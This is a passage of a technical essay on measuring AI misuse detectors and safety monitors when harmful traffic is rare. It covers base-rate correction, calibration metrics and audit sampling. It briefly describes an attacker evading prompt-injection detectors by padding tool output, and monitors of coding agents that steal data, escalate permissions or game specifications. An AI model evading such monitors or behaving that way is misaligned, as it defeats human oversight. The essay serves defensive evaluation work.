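If a classifier is calibrated on a half-harmful mix, such as the training prompts of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a score of 0.99 means about a 1% chance of harm when 1 in 10,000 real exchanges is harmful. Scores of 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999 mean about 9%, 50% and 91%. A balanced test set of a few thousand exchanges is far too small to show which of those three scores is right.

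Experiments in other fields support the correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier for the original data becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. In *Unsupervised Recalibration* (2019), correcting for a new base rate greatly reduced the miscalibration part of the Brier score and left the rest unchanged. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that recalibrating with the deployment base rate consistently gave the lowest Brier score.

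The developer has to supply that base rate, and a wrong guess multiplies the odds by roughly the same factor as the error. If the developer assumes misuse is ten times as common as it is, detector A's flagged exchanges get a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.16, and its total squared error rises from 87.2 to 210. If the developer assumes misuse is ten times rarer than it is, the flagged exchanges get 0.019 and the total is 97. Guessing too low is much safer under the Brier score, since only the high guess does worse than a constant forecast. The low guess also does better under the log score, with a total of 591 against 852, though both beat the constant forecast's 1,021.

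### Reweighting the test set

A developer can also reweight a balanced test set to represent real traffic by counting its harmless cases more heavily. Each harmful case gets a weight of π / π₀ and each harmless case a weight of (1 − π) / (1 − π₀). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to estimate accuracy and net benefit at a new base rate.

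On the test set of 200,000, the weights are 0.0002 for harmful cases and 1.9998 for harmless ones. Scaled up to a million exchanges, they become 0.001 and 9.999. Detector A's 80,000 true alerts then count as 80, and its 42 false alarms count as 420. These counts give a net benefit of 75.8 at a cost threshold of 1%.

The analyst gets MCB, DSC and UNC by applying the odds correction to the detector's scores and then running the CORP method with weighted squared errors. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm must also use the weights when it calculates each block's harmful share. It will merge the same blocks as it would without them, because the weights don't change how the blocks rank by harmful share. Detector A gets the same results as on the million exchanges, with an MCB of 0, a DSC of 12.8 and a UNC of 100.0.

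If an analyst weights the cases but doesn't correct the scores, the MCB will be about 28,100. That figure is right if the developer plans to deploy the uncorrected scores.

Discarding harmful cases until the test set has the right base rate also works, but it wastes data. When Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, the uncertainty interval for one detector's ranking performance was 2.46 times as wide as it was with weighting.

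Weighting can't add information about false alarms beyond what the test set contains. The estimate of 420 false alarms rests on 42 observed cases, so sampling error alone means detector A's precision could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. With only 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, each false alarm in the test would stand for 1,000 in deployment. About two thirds of such tests would have no false alarms, giving an estimated precision of 100%. Most of the others would have one, giving an estimate of about 7%. No test of that size could produce the true figure of 16%. Developers who want to estimate precision should therefore collect far more harmless cases than harmful ones.

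### The assumption behind both corrections

The odds correction and the weights both assume that harmful exchanges get the same mix of scores in real traffic as in the test, and that harmless exchanges do too. Statisticians call a change that affects only the base rate "label shift". Flores, Smith and colleagues argue that label shift describes many medical problems well, because a disease produces much the same symptoms wherever it occurs, even if it is more common in some places. Misuse is similar, since a user's intention shapes what the user writes. But people who want to misuse a model can change their wording once they learn what gets flagged, and the assumption may then fail.

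Abbasi and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily break the assumption. Several of their detectors relied on the length of the text that an agent's tools return, which tended to be shorter in attacked runs. An attacker who plants instructions in that text can also make it longer. Adding 1,200 characters reduced one detector's detection rate from 77% to 3% and another's from 68% to zero. The researchers didn't test whether the longer attacks would still hijack the agent. If detector A's detection rate also fell to 3%, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right, but each flag would still get a corrected score of 0.16.

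New kinds of harmless traffic can hurt a detector's performance as much. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, to imitate an agent with tools the detector had never seen, the first detector's false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. Choosing a threshold that flagged the usual share of new runs brought false alarms down again without labels, but it did not improve its ranking of the runs.

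*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a test for the label shift assumption. Label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a different AUROC on labelled deployment data proves that more than the base rate has changed. An equal AUROC doesn't prove that only the base rate has changed. The share of traffic that a detector flags is easier to measure and can also serve as a warning sign. Detector A should flag about 0.05% of traffic. If it suddenly flags 0.5%, either misuse has become nearly 60 times as common or the scores within a class have changed. The second explanation is usually more plausible.

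### Which harmless cases are in the test?

A hard negative is a harmless case that resembles a harmful one, such as a security engineer's question about how an attack works. The share of hard negatives in a test set can change a detector's precision as much as the base rate does.

Abbasi and colleagues studied a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision at an attack rate of 2% depended on the mix of harmless runs. It was 0.117 if all of them were ordinary, 0.039 if all were hard negatives, and 0.076 overall, with hard negatives making up 27% of harmless runs.

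*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar weakness in detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. One detector had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Across three detector designs, no threshold gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on those prompts.

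The usual remedy for false alarms is to train the detector on hard negatives. When Shire and Kim did this, they almost eliminated false alarms on hard negatives they had curated themselves, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained, even after they added more training examples. A developer who writes the hard negatives for both training and testing may therefore measure an improvement that users never see. Shire and Kim haven't tested whether training examples closer to the public prompts would help.

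LLM Guard, a commercial-style filter, did even worse in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). On a test with hard negatives, it caught none of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.3% of them at 5%.

These tests concentrate difficult cases on purpose, and Shire and Kim warn that the tests' rates are not estimates of false alarms in deployment. A developer can estimate those by measuring the false alarm rate separately for each kind of harmless traffic and weighting each rate by that kind's share of real use. Even a small share can matter. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were security questions and detector A flagged a third of them, its false alarms would rise from 420 to about 750 and its precision would fall from 16% to under 10%.

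### When a detector works on only one benchmark

Neither correction can help if a detector has learned features that exist only in one dataset. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. All five ranked the runs no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. Because those rates are nearly equal, a flag from that detector barely changes the odds of an attack, whatever the base rate is.

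The same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the task was learnable. But much of what they learned may have had little to do with hijacking. In AgentDrift, each category of run came from its own template, and the word "2026" alone was a strong sign that a run was harmless. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run.

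AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor that Abbasi and colleagues hadn't trained on either benchmark, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. But at a 2% attack rate, its precision was only 9.6% with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the precision was 32% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift.

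The study covers one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and only 392 of the AgentDojo runs were harmless. The benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the results can't show which difference caused the failure. The results still give a developer good reason to distrust a detector that has passed tests on only one source of data.

### Where assumed base rates come from

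Some evaluations convert their results to a lower base rate, but the rate they choose may still be far too high. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors in *StepShield* on runs by coding agents, some of which stole data or gave themselves extra permissions. Their best monitor, a prompted language model, had a detection rate of 95.4% and a false alarm rate of 5.6%. At a base rate of 8.1%, which they call realistic, they calculated a precision of 0.60.

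The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in their larger test set, 639 out of 7,935. They describe it as conservative because other sources report failure rates of 24% or more. Some of those sources are benchmarks designed to expose unsafe behaviour, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. If 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, the odds correction would divide the odds by about 88, and precision would fall from 60% to about 1.7%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 0.17%.

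The false alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 108 harmless runs, six of which the monitor flagged. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put precision between 42% and 77% when 8.1% of runs are rogue. All 108 runs were matched to rogue runs with the same task, but most harmless runs in the larger set had no such match, and the monitor may raise fewer false alarms on those.

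*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an agent's early steps that it will later do something unethical. It assumes a base rate of 8%, citing the share of malicious user queries in two collections of chatbot conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the rate of malicious queries is not the same as the rate of model misbehavior, but describes it as the closest available proxy. Also, ToxicChat is about toxic language, a much broader category than requests for weapons help.

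Even at a base rate of 8%, none of the monitors in the benchmark's main comparison reached both a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 25% or less. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% because it flagged no harmless runs, but it missed 31% of the unethical ones. With at most 1,000 harmless runs in the test, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%. If it were, only about 2% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

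### Reporting results when the base rate is unknown

Developers rarely know the real base rate, so by reporting a single precision figure they imply more knowledge than they have. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, recommend stating the assumed base rate alongside precision. A table of precision at several base rates is even more useful, because readers can look up the rate they think is right.

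| Base rate | Precision, detector A | Precision, detector B | B's extra false alarms per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 65% | 4.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 15% | 46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 1.8% | 458 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 4,580 |

*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for finding false citations, includes a similar range of base rates. At a base rate of 2%, only 4% of the entries that GPT-5.1 flagged were false. *HALLMARK* argues that the ranking of tools is nevertheless the same at any base rate, because it depends only on the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate. That holds for precision, where detector A is ahead in every row above, but the better detector to use can still change with the base rate. If one catch is worth 99 wasted reviews, detector B has the higher net benefit when more than about 1 in 2,200 exchanges is harmful, and detector A when fewer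 are. A developer who reports this break-even point needs to know only whether the rate of harmful exchanges in real traffic is above or below it.

Flores, Smith and colleagues instead average net benefit over a range of plausible base rates. They give equal weight to equal steps in the log odds, so a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 has its midpoint near 1 in 1,000. The average is convenient for choosing one detector, but the higher base rates dominate it. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, about 91% of the harmful exchanges in the average come from base rates above 1 in 10,000. A detector could be nearly useless at the lower rates without much effect on its average, so the table should accompany the average.

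Some methods, including those in *Unsupervised Recalibration* and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), estimate the base rate from unlabelled traffic. A simple method subtracts the false alarm rate from the share of traffic flagged, then divides by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For detector A, this gives (0.0005 − 0.00042) / (0.8 − 0.00042), or 0.0001, which is correct. But if the developer's estimate of the false alarm rate is 10% too low, the estimated base rate is about 50% too high. If the false alarm estimate is 20% too high, the estimated base rate is negative. *Unsupervised Recalibration* tested such methods with base rates of 5% and 50%, where small errors in the false alarm rate matter far less.

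Reviewing flags gives a firmer lower limit on the number of harmful exchanges. If reviewers confirm 80 of detector A's flags, at least 80 of the million exchanges are harmful, whatever the false alarm rate was in testing. The upper limit depends on how many harmful exchanges the detector missed, and estimating that requires labeling a sample of the traffic it didn't flag.

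## What have calibration studies of AI safety detectors found?

Correcting a detector's probabilities for the base rate works only if they were well calibrated on the test set, and several studies have checked detectors' calibration. In an early audit (2025), Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. Hu reports in *Safety-Flag* (2026) that the audit found overconfidence and tried corrections that need no retraining. Hu extended this work to general-purpose language models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a new kind of guard, partly because the audit had found existing ones overconfident on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards).

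### Expected calibration error

Both studies rely on the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights the gap between score and harmful share in each bin by the bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |x_k − q_k|

Here n_k is the number of cases in bin k, x_k is their average score and q_k is the share of them that are harmful. MCB uses the same gaps but squares them.

| | ECE | Harmful exchanges found |
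|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0 | 80 |
| A-prime | 0.00037 | 80 |
| Always 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The lowest average ECE among the 13 guards that Lek and colleagues compared was 0.0875, about 240 times A-prime's. All four detectors in the table are very well calibrated by that standard, even though two of them detect no harmful exchanges and A-prime gives a score of 0.9 to exchanges of which only 16% are harmful. A-prime's gap of 0.74 adds little to its ECE because only 0.05% of the exchanges are in that bin. Nearly all the weight falls on harmless exchanges with scores close to zero, where the gap is tiny for any detector that rarely raises an alarm.

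Multiplying the ECE by the number of exchanges makes it easier to interpret. For A-prime, this gives 370, the difference between the 470 harmful exchanges its scores imply and the 100 that exist.

Lek and colleagues compared ShieldGemma 27B and NemoGuard on ToxicChat, a collection of mostly harmless chatbot prompts. ShieldGemma had a slightly lower ECE (0.042 against 0.049) but a much lower F1 score (0.30 against 0.77).

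Hu and Lek and colleagues use a variant of the ECE that compares a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 fall into the same bin because both express 90% confidence. Suppose a detector scores equal numbers of exchanges at 0.9 and 0.1, and that all of the first group and 20% of the second are harmful. The detector's answers are right 90% of the time, matching its confidence, so this ECE is zero even though every score is 0.1 too low.

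### Why the lowest calibration error came with the most misses

Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and gave the same items to six general-purpose models and four dedicated guard models. The general-purpose models chose between two lettered answers, "flag" and "do not flag", and Hu used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. The results below are for the five general-purpose models in the main ranking.

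| | False alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo nevertheless had the lowest ECE of the five. (Qwen2.5-32B's was lower by 0.001, but Hu left it out of the ranking because its runs mixed different levels of numerical precision.)

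One reason is that OLMo's confidence was lower. OLMo was right on 68% of the items, and its ECE implies an average confidence of no more than about 80%. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 80% of the items, but its average confidence was about 99%. The ECE depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model with low accuracy can still have a low ECE if its confidence is also low.

Errors that cancelled out also lowered OLMo's overall ECE. Its ECE was 0.310 on the harmful items and 0.063 on the harmless ones, an average of about 0.187. The overall ECE of 0.127 can be lower than that average only if, in some bins, OLMo was too confident on one kind of item and not confident enough on the other.

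OLMo had a low ECE, but its confidence scores were little help in deciding which answers people should check. Hu simulated sending the half of the items on which each model was least confident to reviewers. With those items removed, Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, while OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, the smallest improvement of any model.

Some of these failures depend on the prompt. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, OLMo missed 80% of the harmful items and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. After Hu swapped the letters for the two answers, OLMo missed 2% of the harmful items and flagged 73% of the harmless ones. A developer therefore needs to test the exact prompt the monitor will use.

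The four dedicated guards had false alarm rates of 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. Their ECEs were also lower, ranging from 0.076 to 0.178 against an average of 0.205. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses were harms outside that policy. WildGuard and Aegis, the two guards with the lowest ECEs, were trained on data that overlapped with two of the benchmarks.

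### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is a standard correction for overconfidence. It divides the log odds of every score by one number, the temperature T:

new log odds = old log odds / T

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at T = 2.7, the best value for OLMo, and 0.62 at T = 9, the best value for Llama.

Hu chose each model's temperature by minimising the log score on half the items, measured the ECE on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 (OLMo) to 6.0 (Mistral). All the temperatures were above 1, so every model had been overconfident. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves a score across 0.5, so the false alarm and miss rates stayed the same.

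A single temperature can't correct a bias towards one answer, which is probably why Llama still had an ECE of 0.118 after scaling. A-prime has the same problem, because its score of 0.9 should be 0.16 and no temperature can lower it below 0.5. A high temperature would also raise the scores of the 999,500 exchanges that A-prime doesn't flag. The temperature with the best log score is about 1.16, which lowers 0.9 only to 0.87 and leaves a total log score of about 1,141. That is worse than the constant forecast's 1,021, whereas full recalibration would reduce the total to 456. Dividing the log odds by a temperature and also adding a constant would correct both of A-prime's scores.

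### When the Brier and log scores disagree

Lek and colleagues' guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. It then labels the text safe or unsafe according to which assumption gave better predictions. They compared it with 12 other guards on seven datasets. The table gives average scores for five of the guards, and lower scores are better.

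| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.166 | 0.51 |

LLaDA-Guard had the best scores of all 13 guards. Llama Guard 4's Brier score was only about 7% worse than ShieldGemma 9B's, but its log score was four times as high and by far the worst of the 13. Some pairs of guards ranked in opposite order on the two scores. Llama Guard 4 had a better Brier score than ShieldGemma 27B but a worse log score, and the same was true of Llama Guard 3 compared with ShieldGemma 9B.

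A few extremely confident errors can make the Brier score and the log score disagree. Suppose two detectors each miss 50 harmful cases in a test of 1,000. One gives those cases a probability of 1%, and the other gives them one in 10 billion. The squared error for each miss is 0.98 for the first detector and 1.00 for the second, so their Brier scores differ by only 0.001. But the log penalty for each miss is 4.6 for the first and 23 for the second, so their log scores differ by 0.92. Temperature scaling would probably remove much of this difference, because it shrinks extreme log-odds the most.

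Lek and colleagues blame overconfidence on the usual way of training guards, which teaches them to predict a one-word verdict. When they made LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly, its average F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.79. But they didn't include this version in their calibration results, so they haven't shown that the training method explains the difference in calibration.

### A target estimated from the model's own outputs

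In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a guard of the same name that predicts, from the beginning of a model's reply, how likely the finished reply is to be unsafe. To get a target for each beginning, they have the model generate 16 continuations, and a second model, CalibEval, classifies each result as safe or unsafe. If CalibEval classifies 4 of the 16 as unsafe, the target is 0.25. Their Brier score compares the guard's prediction with this estimated target instead of the usual observed outcome.

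If r is the probability that CalibEval would call a continuation unsafe, and ProbGuard states x, the expected squared difference from the target is

(x − r)² + r(1 − r)/16

The expected penalty is still lowest at x = r, so this is a proper way to score predictions of CalibEval's verdicts. But the expected penalty for a perfect forecaster is 16 times smaller than in an ordinary Brier score. When r is one half, it is about 0.016, compared with 0.25 for a single outcome. ProbGuard's score of 0.0141 on one dataset, for replies by Qwen3-8B, therefore can't be compared with the Brier scores of other guards in other studies.

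The target also includes CalibEval's mistakes. On a test set with known labels, CalibEval misclassified 5.8% of the safe replies as unsafe. At that error rate, if only 1 reply in 10,000 were unsafe, the average target would be about 0.058, nearly all of it from judging error. A guard that correctly assigned an ordinary reply a probability of 0.0001 would then score worse than one that assigned it 0.058.

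Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard's average Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best alternative. But ProbGuard was trained on targets from the same judge used in the evaluation, while guards such as Llama Guard 3 were trained to classify complete replies and were tested here on only the first ten tokens. The comparison is good evidence that ProbGuard can predict CalibEval's verdicts early, which could help a developer stop a bad reply before the model finishes it. It doesn't establish that a stated risk of 20% means a 20% chance of real harm.

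### Monitors that give only a verdict

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of misbehaviour by other models. Its test set pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with harmless responses to the same tasks. Some examples are safety violations, such as insecure code. Others show sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one suggested in the prompt, or specification gaming, where it exploits a loophole in how a task is checked.

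The monitors' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and those with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Some of this variation may come from how readily each monitor answers "yes" rather than how well it can tell misbehaviour from harmless work. It is impossible to separate the two explanations, or to learn anything about calibration, from the verdicts alone. When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, the monitors missed noticeably fewer safety violations, but false alarms rose sharply.

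Further training mainly helped models detect the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. After a small Qwen model was trained on insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But it then missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. Even after training on all 153,581 examples, which covered all three kinds of misbehaviour, it missed 70% of specification gaming in a test on unfamiliar cases, compared with 49% before further training.

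### Total scores without their parts

None of these studies reports MCB and DSC separately. Lek and colleagues describe lower Brier and log scores as a sign of better calibration, but both scores also reflect discrimination. A developer can't tell from their averages how much of Llama Guard 4's loss would disappear after recalibration. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a full split when they used the CORP method, but they applied it to probes for answerable questions, not to misuse detectors.

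Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state Murphy's split of the Brier score, but their result tables give only total scores. They fine-tuned five guards and calculated an upper limit on each one's average loss on new cases from the same source. The limit depends on the guard's loss on its training data and on how many bits it takes to describe the changes that fine-tuning made. On about 300,000 labelled examples from the BeaverTails benchmark, a version of Llama Guard 3 whose changes took very few bits to describe had a Brier score of 0.128 on test data. With 95% confidence, its expected score on new cases was no higher than 0.145.

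The same guard scored 0.100 with ordinary fine-tuning, but describing the changes took so many bits that the guarantee was useless. The split would show how much of the extra 0.028 recalibration could remove, and therefore how much the guarantee itself worsens the score.

For rare misuse, the guarantee would have to be far tighter. Suppose detector A were an existing guard with fine-tuning changes that took only 80 bits to describe, about the smallest size Lamb and colleagues consider. With a million labelled exchanges, their formula would guarantee an average loss of at most about 0.00025. A constant forecast at the base rate has a loss of 0.0001, so this guarantee would not show that detector A does better.

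### From balanced tests to rare misuse

The false alarm rates in these studies would be too high for detecting rare misuse, even if they stayed the same on real traffic. ShieldGemma 9B had the lowest false alarm rate of the four guards in Hu's test, at 3.8%, which is about 90 times detector A's. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, only about 1 in 760 of its flags would be correct. Hu's test had only about 700 harmless items, too few to confirm a false alarm rate as low as detector A's.

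Hu recommends OLMo when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it has the fewest false alarms of the six general-purpose models. But this comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. If 5% of content is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, OLMo's average loss is 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for a detector that never flags anything. If only 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, OLMo is better than flagging nothing only when catching one harmful item is worth more than about 2,100 wasted reviews.

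A model's ECE changes when harmful items become rarer, even if its error rates stay the same. When nearly all traffic is harmless, a model's overall ECE is close to its ECE on harmless items. OLMo's ECE would fall from 0.127 to about 0.063, although it would still miss more than half of the harmful exchanges. Llama's would rise from 0.368 to about 0.73.

Temperature scaling on a balanced set also has to come before the base-rate correction, and the two steps together can reduce a high score to nearly zero. With Mistral's best temperature of 5.7, an original score of 0.9999 becomes 0.83. Correcting for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 then lowers it to 0.0005, which is too low to justify a review if the threshold for review is 1%.

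Even when a detector has a small expected calibration error (ECE) on a balanced test set, its probabilities are very uncertain once corrected for the rarity of misuse. The lowest ECE in Hu's study was Mistral's, at 0.035 after scaling. Yet an error of only 0.009 in a predicted probability, from 0.99 to 0.999, would raise the corrected risk from 1% to 9%.

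## How can misses be counted when almost none are seen?

The calibration studies had a label for every test case. On real traffic, reviewers usually read only what the detector flags, so a developer learns about false alarms but not about misses. Reviewers who read the 500 exchanges flagged by detector A find 80 harmful ones and 420 harmless ones. The detector flagged every harmful exchange they read, so its miss rate appears to be zero, although the true rate is 20%.

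### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of a cancer screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

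The usual correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies this correction, which it credits to Begg and Greenes, to a breast cancer test. In the screening example, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two thirds) would have cancer, as would 50 of the 400 with normal scans (one in eight). This lowers the estimated detection rate from 91% to 57%.

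Each cancer that doctors found behind a normal scan counts as ten in this calculation. If they had found three instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 69%, and if they had found seven, it would be 49%. The study tested such corrections in simulations and found them inadequate when there are few false negatives, as is usual for a misuse detector. The correction is impossible if nobody has read any of detector A's unflagged exchanges.

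Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

Checking unflagged cases with a weaker method than flagged ones creates a related bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better at both finding disease and ruling it out. A developer would introduce the same bias by having weapons experts review the flagged cases and a cheap language model check the rest.

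### What a random audit can show

Misses can be estimated by reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges, but a sample of 10,000 cannot produce an estimate near Detector A's true detection rate of 80%. The detector leaves 999,500 exchanges unflagged, 20 of them harmful, so the sample contains 0.2 misses on average. About 82% of such audits would find no misses, giving an estimated detection rate of 100%. About 16% would find exactly one, which would imply about 100 misses in total and a detection rate of 44%.

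An audit that finds nothing still sets a limit on the number of misses. If a share p of the unflagged exchanges is harmful, a random sample of n contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula for other levels of confidence. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

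If an audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges finds no misses, the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 misses among the 999,500 unflagged exchanges. Detector A's detection rate could then be as low as 21% (80 of 380 harmful exchanges). A larger audit would lower the limit, but slowly. An audit of 75,000 exchanges that found no misses would lower it to 40 misses, but about four in five audits of that size would find at least one.

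The rule also assumes that reviewers would recognise a miss if they saw one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

Random sampling works better for more common kinds of harm. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) study a European law that requires social media companies to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They argue that companies should report precision and the detection rate, since a company could choose a flattering measure if the law leaves "accuracy" undefined. A company can estimate the detection rate by dividing the number of violations it removed by the estimated total. Facebook has reported that about 2 in 1,000 posts contained hate speech. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain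 about 20 examples, while the same number of exchanges from the running example would contain one.

### How precise are the two error rates?

A developer can avoid the search for misses by testing the detector on cases already known to be harmful. Suppose detector A catches 80 out of 100 such cases. A 95% interval includes every detection rate d that is reasonably compatible with that result:

|0.8 − d| ≤ 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / 100)

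The right-hand side is 1.96 standard errors. Solving for d gives a range from about 71% to 87%, known as the Wilson interval.

The calculation treats the 100 cases as independent. If they came from ten people who each sent ten similar requests, and the detector caught either all or none of each person's requests, the test would effectively contain only ten cases. The interval around 8 in 10 would then run from 49% to 94%.

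Measuring the false alarm rate takes far more cases because the rate is so small. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 7,100 harmless exchanges without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.042%. Detector A would probably fail this test, since it would raise three false alarms on average in that many exchanges. The next table shows how precisely larger samples would measure its rate if the number of false alarms matched the average.

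| Harmless exchanges | False alarms | 95% interval for the false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7,143 | 3 | 0.009% to 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 42 | 0.030% to 0.057% |
| 1,000,000 | 420 | 0.038% to 0.046% |

The developer can get the last row without labeling a million exchanges by running detector A on a million real exchanges and having reviewers read only the 500 it flags. The reviewers find 420 false alarms, and the number of harmless exchanges is very close to a million whether the detector missed 20 harmful ones or 300. Real traffic therefore gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate and of precision from only 500 labels, but it provides almost no information about the miss rate.

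### Sampling by score band

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious exchanges. Detector A gives all its unflagged exchanges the same score, so the developer needs another way to rank them. Suppose a larger language model ranks them, and the 5,000 most suspicious contain 15 of the 20 misses. Reviewers again read 10,000 exchanges, but choose 2,500 of them from these 5,000.

| | Exchanges | Misses | Number read | Weight | Misses found on average |
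|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 5,000 | 15 | 2,500 | 2 | 7.5 |
| All others | 994,500 | 5 | 7,500 | 132.6 | 0.04 |

Each exchange's weight is one divided by the probability that reviewers read it. The developer estimates the total number of misses by adding up the weights of the misses that reviewers find. A miss that reviewers read with probability p adds 1/p when they read it and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. As Wei and colleagues point out, the estimate is therefore correct on average even if the model that ranks the exchanges is poor. The only requirement is that every exchange has some chance of selection.

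A poor ranking does make the estimate less precise. With the ranking above, the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses is about 26, compared with 44 for a random audit. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated drawing 60 cases from each of ten score bands. The standard deviation of the detection rate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. The events its classifier was used to detect, such as companies discussing wages, are much more common than misuse.

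The boundaries between the bands matter too. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, notes that scores for rare events cluster near zero, so bands of equal width put most harmless cases into one band and leave several others nearly empty. It uses bands with equal numbers of cases. Ten such bands would still be too coarse for misuse, because the highest would contain about 100,000 exchanges. A very small top band, like the one in the table, is more useful.

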